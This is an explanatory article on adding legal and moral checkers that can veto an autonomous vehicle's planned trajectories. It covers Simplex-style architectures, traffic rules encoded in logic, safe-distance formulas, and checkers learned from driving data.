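# Separate legal and moral checkers for autonomous vehicles: whether they can be built, and the problem of ill-defined morality

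## What it means to check a driving plan separately

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that software drives for all or part of a journey. Many times a second, a part of the software called the planner decides where the vehicle will go over the next few seconds. Its output is a trajectory, which is a path along the road with a speed at each moment. Many planners today are neural networks trained on records of driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, attributes much of the complaint that they are "black boxes" to the difficulty of finding the cause of a failure in a jointly trained system.

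One approach is to leave the planner unchanged and add a separate checker that judges each proposed trajectory against a constraint and can reject it. The constraint is usually physical. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Scene Narration* that established methods for supervising a vehicle as it drives work on distances and speeds. But a constraint could also be a traffic law, or a moral requirement such as not putting a cyclist at risk to save a passenger a few seconds.

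### The path of one decision

An autonomous car might come up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. Its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data, which the software turns into a picture of the scene that includes the lane edges, the cyclist and an oncoming van. The software then predicts that the cyclist will probably ride straight on and that the van will arrive in six seconds. On that basis, the planner proposes a trajectory, in this case an overtake that leaves the cyclist 80 centimetres of room.

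The checker now examines the proposal. A collision checker may well accept it, since the car hits nobody. A legal checker would reject it if the law requires cars to pass bicycles by at least 1.5 metres. This rejection is called a veto, and what the car does instead, here slowing down and following the bicycle, is called the fallback. If the checker accepts the trajectory, the controller turns it into steering and braking, and a fraction of a second later the cycle starts again.

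In older designs, each of these steps is a separate program. In "end-to-end" designs, one trained system turns sensor data into a trajectory, though Guan and colleagues note that many such systems still produce object lists and lane maps along the way, which a checker can use. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer, already used in its robotaxis, that verifies the learned model's trajectories.

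In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a research system tested in simulation, the planner proposes several trajectories. The checker uses a separate detector's picture of the scene to score each one on collisions, staying within the drivable area, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. It rejects any trajectory that scores below a fixed threshold. The car then follows whichever remaining trajectory the planner ranks highest. If none remain, the system has to find another course of action.

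What the car does after a veto deserves as much thought as the veto itself. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a sequence of fallbacks for robots in general. The robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, then a short reverse to the last position from which it had an acceptable option, then a wider search for new plans, and finally a call to a human operator. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), the car always keeps a fallback ready. It adopts a new plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step; otherwise it drives the fallback it worked out one step earlier. If the car starts in a safe state and never underestimates where other road users could get to, a safe trajectory exists at every step. The second condition is less certain to hold, because the method assumes in practice that other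 road users follow certain traffic rules.

A cautious fallback can still cause harm. Guan and colleagues warn that emergency braking too often can create a risk of rear-end crashes. A car that stops dead may also block a junction or an ambulance, so a legal or moral checker would have to judge the fallback too, and sometimes choose the less bad of two unacceptable options.

### Three places where a constraint can act

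A veto is the last point at which developers can impose a constraint on a vehicle. The earliest is training, when they can add a penalty to the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, whenever the planner produces a trajectory that hits something or breaks a rule. This is easy to do, but it discourages violations without preventing them. Li and colleagues cite the planner VAD, whose constraints are training losses that nothing enforces once the car is driving. Guan and colleagues write that the weights on such penalties can also overfit to the benchmark or make the car too cautious.

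The planner then chooses among candidate trajectories. Many planners rank the candidates by a score, and a rule can enter that score as a penalty. The car will then break the rule if obeying it would add larger penalties elsewhere. Suppose that crossing a solid line adds five penalty points and each second of delay adds one. The car will wait four seconds behind a stopped van, but it will cross the line to avoid waiting six. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) also describes a stricter variant, in which the planner may search only among trajectories that satisfy an inequality such as *d* ≥ *d*<sub>min</sub>, where *d* is the gap to the car in front. This enforces the rule, but the planner is still checking its own plan, using its own estimate of where the car in front is.

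The veto acts last, on a finished trajectory. It needs no access to the planner's inner workings, so engineers can retrain or replace the planner and keep the checker. But as Guan and colleagues observe, a filter that operates only on finished trajectories may prevent collisions without improving the reasoning behind those trajectories. Developers can use all three methods together.

These options differ in whether they impose hard or soft constraints. No accepted trajectory may violate a hard constraint, while violating a soft one counts against a trajectory but can be outweighed. Training penalties and scores are soft. A veto is hard, but only for whatever it tests. If a checker tests a combined score against a threshold, a trajectory with poor lane keeping can still pass if it makes good progress, so the constraint on lane keeping is soft. *AutoAgent0* uses both kinds, with some absolute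 conditions and a threshold on a combined score.

Whether a checker is rule-based or learned is a separate matter. People write the conditions of a rule-based checker as logic or formulas. One condition might reject an overtake if the gap to the cyclist falls below 1.5 metres at any moment. Anyone can read the condition, and after a veto an engineer can see which condition failed. A learned checker gets its conditions from data. Developers might collect thousands of recorded overtakes, ask people which ones were too close, and train a network to predict the answers. That network could learn to account for factors no one had thought to write down, such as a wet road or a child wobbling on a bike. But it is hard to find out why the network rejects a plan, and testing it on familiar roads gives little indication of how it will perform on unfamiliar ones.

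### False vetoes and missed violations

A checker can make two kinds of error. It can reject an acceptable trajectory (a false veto) or let through one that breaks the constraint (a missed violation).

Even a low error rate can produce frequent false vetoes, because the checker runs so often. A checker that examines ten trajectories a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects 1 acceptable trajectory in 100,000, that comes to 0.36 false vetoes an hour, or one needless intervention about every 2.8 hours of driving. Real errors tend to cluster, because consecutive checks look at almost the same scene. If each mistake lasted three seconds, or thirty checks, the same error rate would mean one needless intervention about every 83 hours, which is still a lot of unexplained braking over the life of a car.

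Missed violations have to be calculated differently, because the checker can miss a violation only when the planner proposes one. If the planner does so once in 1,000 hours and the checker misses one case in ten, the car commits a violation every 10,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would then have one violation a day, compared with 3,600 false vetoes at the rate above. A stricter checker would miss fewer violations but issue more false vetoes.

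*AutoAgent0* reports what happened when its developers added a checker, and then further parts, to an existing planner on simulated routes with unusual hazards.

| Set-up | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With a rule-based veto and a cautious fallback | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With a more accurate picture of the scene as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
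| With a search for alternative manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |

The veto alone removed nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because it could only drive cautiously or stop after a veto. Part of the problem was that the checker made mistakes about what was on the road. Both columns improved once the system added missed road users and removed objects that were not there. The last row shows the trade-off again, since a car that tries to get round an obstacle finishes more routes than one that brakes, but also hits more things. The developers also tried six other supervision methods on the same planner, and all six lowered the share of successful routes.

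Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, separated the two errors more cleanly. They made a simulated car blind to a stationary obstacle by replaying the controls it had used on an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected car crashed in all ten runs, while a safety layer that detects obstacles by lidar and brakes for them prevented every crash. They then moved the obstacle into the neighbouring lane, where it was harmless. The unprotected car finished all its runs, but the protected one finished only 10% because the safety layer could not tell one lane from another and kept braking. When the safety layer received lane positions from the car's main software, the figure rose to 70%. These are small experiments with stationary obstacles, but they show that braking for anything nearby can make a checker excellent at preventing crashes and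 very poor at letting safe plans proceed.

A supervisor can do harm even without vetoing anything. Li and colleagues attached a monitor to a language-guided driving model to catch cases where the car steered against its instructions. The monitor never detected such a case in their tests, but when combined with their improved scene descriptions, it still made the driving worse because it also limited the car's controls and so cut evasive manoeuvres short. For reasons like these, Guan and colleagues want developers to publish what triggers a safety filter, how often it intervenes, and how its interventions affect progress and comfort.

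### The Simplex architecture

The idea of using a simple, trusted system to supervise a complex, untrusted one is older than the driverless car. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The resulting design, called the Simplex architecture, has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software safely.

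Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it of a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified program allows it only to rearrange the items, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program fails the check or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list, so the final list is correct whatever errors the fast program makes.

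Control is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's monitor instead checks something easier, whether the system would still be within the limits of stability after the command. It rejects the command if the system might be outside them; otherwise "we give it the benefit of doubt". Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one whose control laws come from the older 747. The first controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the second can handle.

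Cars now use later versions of this design. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, writes that Nvidia's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a learned end-to-end system in parallel with a "classical safety stack". In TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive says that an evaluator hands over to the simpler classical stack when confidence is low. This is a looser trigger than the violated condition in Sha's design.

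Bansal and colleagues, who include Sha, state exactly what the design guarantees. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of actions that satisfy the constraint when the vehicle is in state *x*. Assume that every action the checker accepts is in *S*(*x*). Assume also that the vehicle starts in a state where a fallback in *S*(*x*) exists, and that each fallback leads to another such state. Then every action the vehicle takes satisfies the constraint, because it is either one that the checker accepted or a fallback. The proof takes a few lines, and the result depends mainly on the assumptions. The first assumption rules out missed violations, but nothing in the theorem limits false vetoes, so a checker that rejected every action would still meet that assumption.

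The theorem also assumes that someone has defined *S*(*x*). Bansal and colleagues can define it for obstacles using geometry. Their lidar method is certain to detect any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the software. From this they calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

### Law, morality and the views about checking them

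A legal or moral checker would need a standard to take the place of that geometry. The law supplies a text and courts that interpret it. German law, for example, requires drivers to keep a "sufficient" distance, which a computer cannot measure. Manas and colleagues describe how researchers turned this requirement into a formula using court decisions and the German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speedometer reading, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. People can dispute the formula, but they can check it against the statute and the court decisions. A moral checker has no written source or court to rely on. If two people disagree about whether a legal but close overtake wrongs the cyclist, no statute or binding ruling settles the question.

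People disagree about whether engineers can build a legal or a moral checker, and whether the moral kind fails because the engineering is not good enough or because there is nothing definite to build. The most direct approach is to write the rules as logic and have a checker veto any plan that breaks them. Others would train the checker on driving records or human judgments, because they think no list of rules fully covers good driving. A third group doubts that a checker should veto plans and would rank constraints by priority, as in a "rulebook", so that the car breaks the least important one when it cannot keep them all. Some philosophers and engineers would build one checker for each major ethical theory and compare the verdicts. Sceptics reply that morality is too contested, or too dependent on context, for any checker to capture. Others think a moral checker is unnecessary because traffic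 law and the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others, already cover what matters.

These views differ on whether the law covers all the moral questions or leaves some that only a moral checker could catch. They also differ on whether a separate checker fails independently of the planner. If the same dirty camera lens causes errors in both, the check is much less useful than it appears.

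## Traffic rules written as logic that can reject a plan

A legal checker made of written rules has the practical advantage that people can read it, compare it with the law, and change it when the law changes. In January 2022, for example, a revision of the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads, extended pedestrians' priority at junctions. Drivers turning into a side road already had to give way to people crossing it, and since the revision they should also give way to people waiting to cross. Developers would have to retrain a planner that had learned the old habit from recordings made before 2022, whereas a rule-based checker would need one more condition.

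Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software translates into the programming language Prolog. In their design, the rules check actions that a learned driving model proposes, and a car could load a different set when it enters another country. Their version of Rule 170 of the Highway Code requires a vehicle at a junction to give way to any pedestrian who is crossing or waiting to cross. The Code limits this duty to the road that the driver is turning into or out of, but the encoded rule covers the whole junction, so a car driving straight on might stop for someone on a side road that it was never going to enter. A lawyer who has never programmed can find this mistake by comparing the rule with the Code, and correcting it takes one line.

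Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code and wrote 313 Prolog rules for autonomous cars. Some of the Code's rules needed several entries, and others, such as the one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility, did not apply. Each entry lists the facts that trigger it, what the car intends to do, and the resulting actions, labelled "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice. The program keeps the Code's repetitions so that the two are easier to compare. A sample query took about a thousandth of a second. The program only advises the car, but a checker could compare its output with a proposed trajectory. An inspector could also use it to find out which rule a car broke without seeing the manufacturer's source code.

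A checker built from written conditions can also be proved correct, which is very hard to do for a neural network. Manas and colleagues describe checkers for which researchers used Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to prove the monitoring logic correct. A bug cannot cause such a checker to miss a violation of the formula, though the formula may still represent the law poorly.

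### From an article of law to a number

Before a computer can apply an article of law, somebody has to find the conditions in it, replace each one with something the car can measure, and combine the measurements in a formula. For example, Article 38(3) of China's road traffic regulations prohibits vehicles from passing a red light, but lets a vehicle turn right if it does not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal version of this article from LawBreaker, an earlier tool that generates situations in which driving software breaks traffic laws.

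Under the prohibition, the car has to stop if the light is red, the car has reached the line, and it is not turning right. The driving software already has data on the light's colour and the car's direction. "Reached the line" becomes a distance to the stop line of less than 2 metres, and "stop" becomes a speed below 0.5 metres per second at some moment in the next three seconds. The formalisation added these numbers, which are not in the article, to make the rule less vague.

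Signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over time, joins the pieces together. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a number, such as speed < 0.5. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". Two more deal with time: □ means "at every moment", and ◇<sub>[0,3]</sub> means "at some moment in the next three seconds". Leaving out a second way of measuring the distance, the prohibition is:

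□ ( (light = red ∧ distance < 2 ∧ ¬ turning right) → ◇<sub>[0,3]</sub> (speed < 0.5) )

A checker could simply test whether a trajectory makes this formula true. But the formula also gives each trajectory a robustness, a number that measures by how much the trajectory satisfies or violates it. For a condition such as speed < 90, the robustness at each moment is 90 minus the speed. The other parts of the language follow fixed rules, where ρ stands for robustness:

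- ρ(¬*A*) = −ρ(*A*)
- ρ(*A* ∧ *B*) = the smaller of ρ(*A*) and ρ(*B*)
- ρ(*A* ∨ *B*) = the larger of ρ(*A*) and ρ(*B*)
- ρ(□*A*) = the smallest value of ρ(*A*) over time
- ρ(◇*A*) = the largest value of ρ(*A*) over time

*A* → *B* means "either *A* is false or *B* is true", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(*A*) and ρ(*B*). A car that reaches a maximum of 85 km/h where the limit is 90 has a robustness of 5. Sun and colleagues count a robustness of zero or less as a violation.

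They work through a trajectory in which a car drives straight towards a light that is about to change:

| Seconds ahead | Distance to stop line | Predicted light | Robustness of the plan so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.00 m | green | 42.00 |
| 2 | 30.66 m | yellow | 28.66 |
| 4 | 19.17 m | yellow | 17.17 |
| 6 | 8.15 m | yellow | 6.15 |
| 8 | 0.75 m past it | red | 0 |

For the first six seconds the car satisfies the formula mainly because it is far from the line, so the robustness is the distance minus 2 metres. At eight seconds the light is red and the car is past the line, still moving at almost 4 metres per second. The robustness falls to zero, and a checker with a veto would reject the trajectory.

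The result is exactly zero, even though the car has run the light, because the software stores colours as numbers and a test for equality, such as light = red, scores zero at best. As a result, this part of the formula can never score below zero, however fast the car is going. Robustness also compares metres with metres per second and with colour codes, so "by how much" has a clear meaning only when a formula uses one kind of quantity. This hardly matters for a simple veto, but it matters more for software that uses the number to decide how much to change.

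The exception for right turns has a worse problem. Under the formula, if no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within 20 metres, a car turning right on red has to be moving within two seconds. The article only permits the turn, so a driver who preferred to wait for green would violate the formula without breaking the law. When a pedestrian does have priority, this formula places no condition on the turning car, so another rule would have to provide the protection in the article. Anyone who compares the formula with the article can find both discrepancies, which is a good reason to write rules as formulas, but someone does have to make the comparison.

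### How much distance is safe

The numbers in a formula can matter more than its logic. The clearest case is following distance. The usual reference is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a 2017 model by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It calculates how large a gap a car needs in case the car in front suddenly brakes hard.

The model assumes a bad case. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react (the same letter as robustness, but a different quantity) and accelerates at a rate *a* the whole time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*<sub>r</sub>, while the front car brakes at no more than *b*<sub>f</sub>. If the cars start at speeds *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub>, the smallest safe gap is

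*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*<sub>r</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>f</sub>)

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². Before it responds, the rear car covers 7.9 metres and reaches 16.5 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 34.0 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 14.1 metres. The required gap is therefore 27.8 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 22.7 metres and the required gap falls to 16.5 metres.

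So a trajectory that stays 20 metres behind the front car would have a robustness of −7.8 metres under the first assumption and +3.5 metres under the second. A checker using the first assumption would veto it and a checker using the second would accept it, even though both would have applied the same formula correctly to the same measurements.

The law narrows the choice of parameters but doesn't settle it. The German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 27 metres at 54 km/h, which is close to the formula's result for gentle braking. At 100 km/h it gives 50 metres, while the formula requires 73 metres if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and 37 if it brakes at 6. With the other values fixed, matching the rule of thumb would take a braking rate of about 4.1 m/s² at the lower speed and 5.1 at the higher, so no single rate reproduces it. Choosing the larger gap causes more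 false vetoes and perhaps leads other drivers to keep moving into the space. The smaller gap relies on the car always braking harder, even on a wet road.

### Rule checks on working driving software

In *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), Toyota's self-driving division, Woven Planet, put a rule-based checker on a real car to screen trajectories from a neural-network planner trained on 300 hours of human driving. The checker vetoed any trajectory that failed one of three tests. It first tested whether the car could physically follow the trajectory, using limits on acceleration, curvature and sudden changes in either. It then tested whether the trajectory would run a stop sign or red light, violate another road user's right of way, or leave the drivable surface. Finally, it compared the trajectory with the predicted positions of other road users to check for overlaps and for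 gaps that were too small.

The fallback was more flexible than an emergency stop. The software generated a range of trajectories along the lane, some holding speed, some keeping a distance from the car ahead and some stopping. It ran the same tests on each and followed the acceptable one closest to the planner's original proposal.

Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in a simulator with scenes from 80 hours of recorded driving. The checker reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles and close calls from 74.5 to 45.0. Uncomfortable braking fell from 312.8 events to 24.2, so the vetoes did not make the ride rougher. However, the car more often fell behind the recorded human driver while travelling at least 5 metres per second slower. These events, which the researchers call passiveness, rose from 213.9 to 277.0. With the checker in place, safety and comfort problems also stayed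 rare when the planner had trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which supports the idea that engineers can keep a checker while the planner changes. The car then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the time.

These results are much better evidence for checking collisions than for checking legality, because none of the events that Vitelli and colleagues counted is a traffic offence as such. They show the checker preventing the car from running a red light in one case and making it yield in another, but they do not report how often the car broke the law with and without the checker. They also describe a failure in simulation. The last trajectory that the checker had accepted took the car close to the dividing line, an oncoming vehicle then changed speed, and no fallback left a comfortable distance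 between them. The checker had no rule about how close the car could get to the edge of its lane.

Sun and colleagues tested legality more directly. Their system, REDriver, computes the robustness of each trajectory and, when it falls below a chosen threshold, repairs the trajectory instead of rejecting it. In the red-light example, the first value below the threshold of 10 is 6.15, at six seconds. REDriver calculates that changing the car's distance from the line would raise the robustness most, so it moves that point of the trajectory back by 7.7 metres, which raises the value to 13.85.

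REDriver leaves the rest of the trajectory unchanged, so the repaired plan has the car cover 3.3 metres in one two-second interval and 16.6 metres in the next, and it still ends beyond the red light. The method works only because the planner produces a new trajectory many times a second and REDriver can correct each one before the car gets that far. A veto does not depend on correcting later plans if the fallback is itself a complete, lawful trajectory.

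Sun and colleagues ran REDriver in a simulator on Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They used junctions where Apollo had often broken the traffic-light rules in tests with LawBreaker, and ran each set-up 100 times. The table shows in how many runs the car obeyed those rules.

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, best of 13 thresholds | REDriver, threshold of 1.0 |
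|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 |

The middle column shows REDriver at its best, because Sun and colleagues picked the threshold after seeing the results. But at the first two junctions every threshold from 0.2 to 0.9 gave at least 85 lawful runs, so the gain there does not depend on one particular setting. At 1.0 the system began to correct plans that needed no correction, and the share of trajectories it altered rose from 4–8% to 17–52%, depending on the junction. Many lawful trajectories have a robustness of exactly 1, probably because the software's numeric codes for green and red lights differ by 1. In other benchmark scenarios, REDriver raised compliance with rules on lane changes, speed limits and traffic lights by 30 to 44 percentage points. Sun and colleagues could not test several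 other rules, including those on overtaking and fog lights, because the simulator did not support them.

Without REDriver, Apollo was too hesitant at the first two junctions and sometimes stopped at a green light when it had room to drive on. REDriver got it moving, and the average journey at the double-lined junction fell from 71 seconds to 45. A checker that could only veto a plan and stop the car would not have helped here, because stopping was the violation. REDriver made little difference at the T-junction, where traffic was heavy, because Apollo often issued an emergency stop command that overrode any repaired trajectory.

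Checking and repairing a trajectory was fast, never taking more than 12 milliseconds. But Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data are accurate, and errors in the data could cause both the planner and the checker to make mistakes.

### Vague terms

Red lights and stop lines are among the easier parts of traffic law. Under Rule 125 of the Highway Code, drivers should adapt their speed to the conditions, and the rule gives no formula for doing so. A group led from the University of Surrey has supplied one. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, give the car four separate speed thresholds, for the road layout, nearby road users, the weather and visibility. The lowest one applies:

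desired speed = min(layout, road users, weather, visibility)

If a bend allows 60 km/h, nearby pedestrians 40, rain 50 and visibility 70, the car breaks the encoded rule if it drives faster than 40. Similarly, for Rule 126, on following distance, the program multiplies a normal stopping distance by the largest of several factors for traffic, visibility, the road surface and the vehicle. "Rule H", the hierarchy of road users, becomes a list of situations in which a car has to yield, such as when a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing.

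Each formula replaces a judgement with a decision that is not in the Code. Taking the lowest speed means that rain and pedestrians together require no more caution than pedestrians alone. Taking the largest factor means that fog on a wet road requires no more distance than the worse of the two conditions. Many careful drivers would disagree with these results. The yielding check has a different gap, because it tests whether the car begins to slow down, not whether it gives way.

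The rules also need facts about the scene, which come from a vision-language model, a neural network that can answer questions about images. It uses the front camera's image to classify statements such as "the road is wet" as true or false. The developers' instructions require consistent answers, so the model should not label the road both wet and dry. A logic program uses the answers to choose the thresholds, and another program estimates where the car would be shortly after a proposed action. The checker therefore depends on a learned model even though every rule is written down. If that model mistakes ice for a wet road, the checker will apply the wrong threshold even when its logic works correctly. Dagda and colleagues report no error rate for the model's answers.

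They used the rules as a training reward, not as a veto. The planner gained points for proposing actions that satisfied the rules and lost points for violations and for departing from an expert's driving. They tested it offline on about 3,600 images from a simulator, so no car drove the proposed actions. The overall pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. Because the same checks supplied both the reward and the test, this shows that a planner can learn to satisfy the formulas, but not that it adapts its speed as the Highway Code intends.

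The extra training improved compliance with some rules much more than others. Before it, the planner failed every yielding check and obeyed the speed rule on icy roads only 43.6% of the time. It had learned from demonstrations that did not always follow the rules. After the training, the best version passed all the checks in both categories. Pass rates for following distance started between 75% and 87%, depending on conditions, and rose by only about two to four percentage points. A veto would still be useful, because a planner can keep breaking a rule it was trained to follow.

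The missing numbers can come from human driving data and police practice as well as court decisions. Manas and colleagues describe a monitor that judges when a car's sideways drift interferes with others, using a threshold based on hundreds of lane changes by human drivers. They also describe an encoding of speed limits with a 5% tolerance, to match how the police enforce them. Data on human driving can make a checker less likely to reject ordinary behaviour, but what drivers do may not be what the law asks of them.

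Another option is to leave a vague term undefined, which is partly how Collenette and colleagues covered so much of the Highway Code. Their program's advice to a car can include a legal requirement to show consideration for others, but they say that defining consideration is beyond the scope of their work. Broad coverage can therefore leave the car to interpret the difficult terms, whereas Dagda and colleagues define their terms numerically but cover only three rules. According to Manas and colleagues, most research deals with a subset of the rules, and encoding the full traffic code of even one country remains a daunting task.

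Developers also have to decide which rules justify a veto. A simulation by Collenette and colleagues suggests that a checker enforcing only the "must" rules, which have the force of law, would accept some bad driving. Their simulated car, which they called "morally bankrupt", obeyed every "must" and ignored every "should". It stopped at red lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower vehicle and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The simulation was very simple, with three situations on a grid. Turning every "should" into a hard constraint would make the checker reject some reasonable driving, because these rules are worded as advice so that drivers can depart from them when they have good reason.

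### Exceptions that nobody has listed

Even a precise rule has exceptions, and many of them are not in the text. Sartor and Wyner give the example of a driver who moves past a red light to make room for an emergency vehicle. A checker that contains only the rule about red lights would reject that plan.

Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in AI and law, examined the problem in a 2017 study of Dutch traffic law. Sartor and Wyner build on this study, as do Collenette and colleagues. Most Dutch traffic rules are concrete, and Prakken thinks logic can represent them well. But a general article also forbids anyone to endanger or obstruct traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions, and it overrides the specific rules, so a manoeuvre they permit or even require becomes unlawful if it would cause danger. Every specific rule therefore has an implied exception, and nobody can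 list in advance all the situations it covers.

Defeasible logic, a family of logics in which some rules can override others, can handle conflicting traffic rules. Dutch law, for example, requires drivers to keep as far to the right as possible, exempts them in motorway traffic jams, and requires everyone to follow a police officer's directions. In ordinary logic, these rules contradict each other when an officer directs a car in a motorway traffic jam to the right. In defeasible logic, a conclusion holds if an applicable rule supports it and stronger rules override any applicable rules against it. A specific rule overrides a more general one, so the traffic jam exemption overrides the rule about keeping right. Dutch law ranks an officer's directions above both.

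This ranking handles exceptions that somebody has written down. Engineers can convert it into plain conditions for a checker, such as "keep right unless the car is in a motorway traffic jam or an officer directs otherwise." Collenette and colleagues mention an Australian project that used defeasible logic for Queensland's overtaking rules and had experts interpret the results. Manas and colleagues describe a similar system in which a base rule forbids crossing a solid line and a second layer allows it, with caution, to get past a stalled vehicle. The system can then record that the car crossed the line for a permitted reason. Rulebooks also rank rules that conflict when neither is an exception to the other.

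Defeasible logic determines which rule takes priority once the facts are given, but it cannot identify a new kind of danger for which no one has written a condition. It is easy to add the exception "unless obeying this rule would cause danger" and give it the highest priority. However, the logic can apply that exception correctly only after someone or something has established that the danger exists, which is the judgement the rules were meant to replace.

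In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2024) used Logical English to simulate an ambulance and an ordinary car that each entered a junction on red. Their program excused the ambulance and marked the car's violation as punishable, which was straightforward because "ambulance" is a category the program can look up. In their later Logical English framework, Sartor and Wyner accept that no list of abnormal situations can be complete, and add a general exception for any vehicle with a justification. The sample code does not test what the justification is, so it would excuse a car that was running late as well as one taking a patient to hospital. They describe this part as a proof of concept. To finish it, someone would have to define a good justification, which is as hard as listing the exceptions.

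Prakken suggests a more modest approach, in which a manufacturer adopts a policy that ensures the car complies with a vague rule without having to capture the rule's full meaning. For instance, Dutch drivers must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to do so reasonably. A checker could require a stop whenever gentle braking would be enough. Government and industry could agree on such policies so that each company would not have to invent its own. This may well be sufficient for routine driving, which is most driving.

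However, a cautious policy leads to more false vetoes, and the law also limits how slowly a car can drive. Police in California once stopped a Google self-driving car that was holding up traffic at 24 miles per hour in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 on such roads for safety. The state's traffic code forbids driving slowly enough to block the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, and it doesn't specify that speed either.

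## Checkers learned from driving data

The main argument for learning a checker from data is that written rules contain vague terms and leave out exceptions. Some of the largest developers of self-driving cars have concluded that nobody can write down good driving in full. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says that programmers cannot simply list the variables that make a good driver. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says the company dropped its older hand-engineered design because "codifying human values was really difficult". Both were talking about planners. Checking a plan can be easier than making one, as in Sha's sorting example, but a checker for considerate driving still needs much of the same knowledge as a considerate driver.

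Recordings of human driving contain some of that knowledge. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored recordings of trained drivers with a widely used set of fixed rules for grading planners. Under one of these rules, a car fails lane keeping if it spends more than two seconds over half a metre from the centre of its lane. The drivers had almost perfect scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but they failed lane keeping in 10% to 13% of the recordings. They often had good reason, such as leaving more room for a stopped vehicle. The lead researcher then compared 663 human trajectories with alternatives that made a different trade-off between lane keeping and progress, and preferred the human one in 92% of cases. That is one person's opinion, but a checker that enforced the half-metre rule would reject a good deal of sensible driving. No traffic code states how far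 to move over for a parked van with its door open, but a large set of recordings probably contains many examples.

### Learning from good examples only

A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam or as wanted. In most driving records, nobody has labelled any violations, and developers treat everything as acceptable. Researchers call this one-class data. A checker cannot learn what to reject from such data alone, because accepting every trajectory would produce no errors on it. If the checker instead accepted only trajectories within the recorded range, it would veto anything unusual, including a safe response to a new situation.

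Developers cannot easily collect the missing examples, because staging violations on real roads is dangerous and serious ones are rare in ordinary traffic. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) examined four large collections of recorded traffic and found that at most 0.42% of road users came within two seconds of a collision. *Understanding Real-World Traffic Safety through RoadSafe365 Benchmark* (2026) gathers 36,196 dashcam and surveillance videos because models trained on routine driving are poor at recognising accidents and violations. Such videos can help a model recognise a crash, but they rarely come with the exact speeds and distances that a trajectory checker needs.

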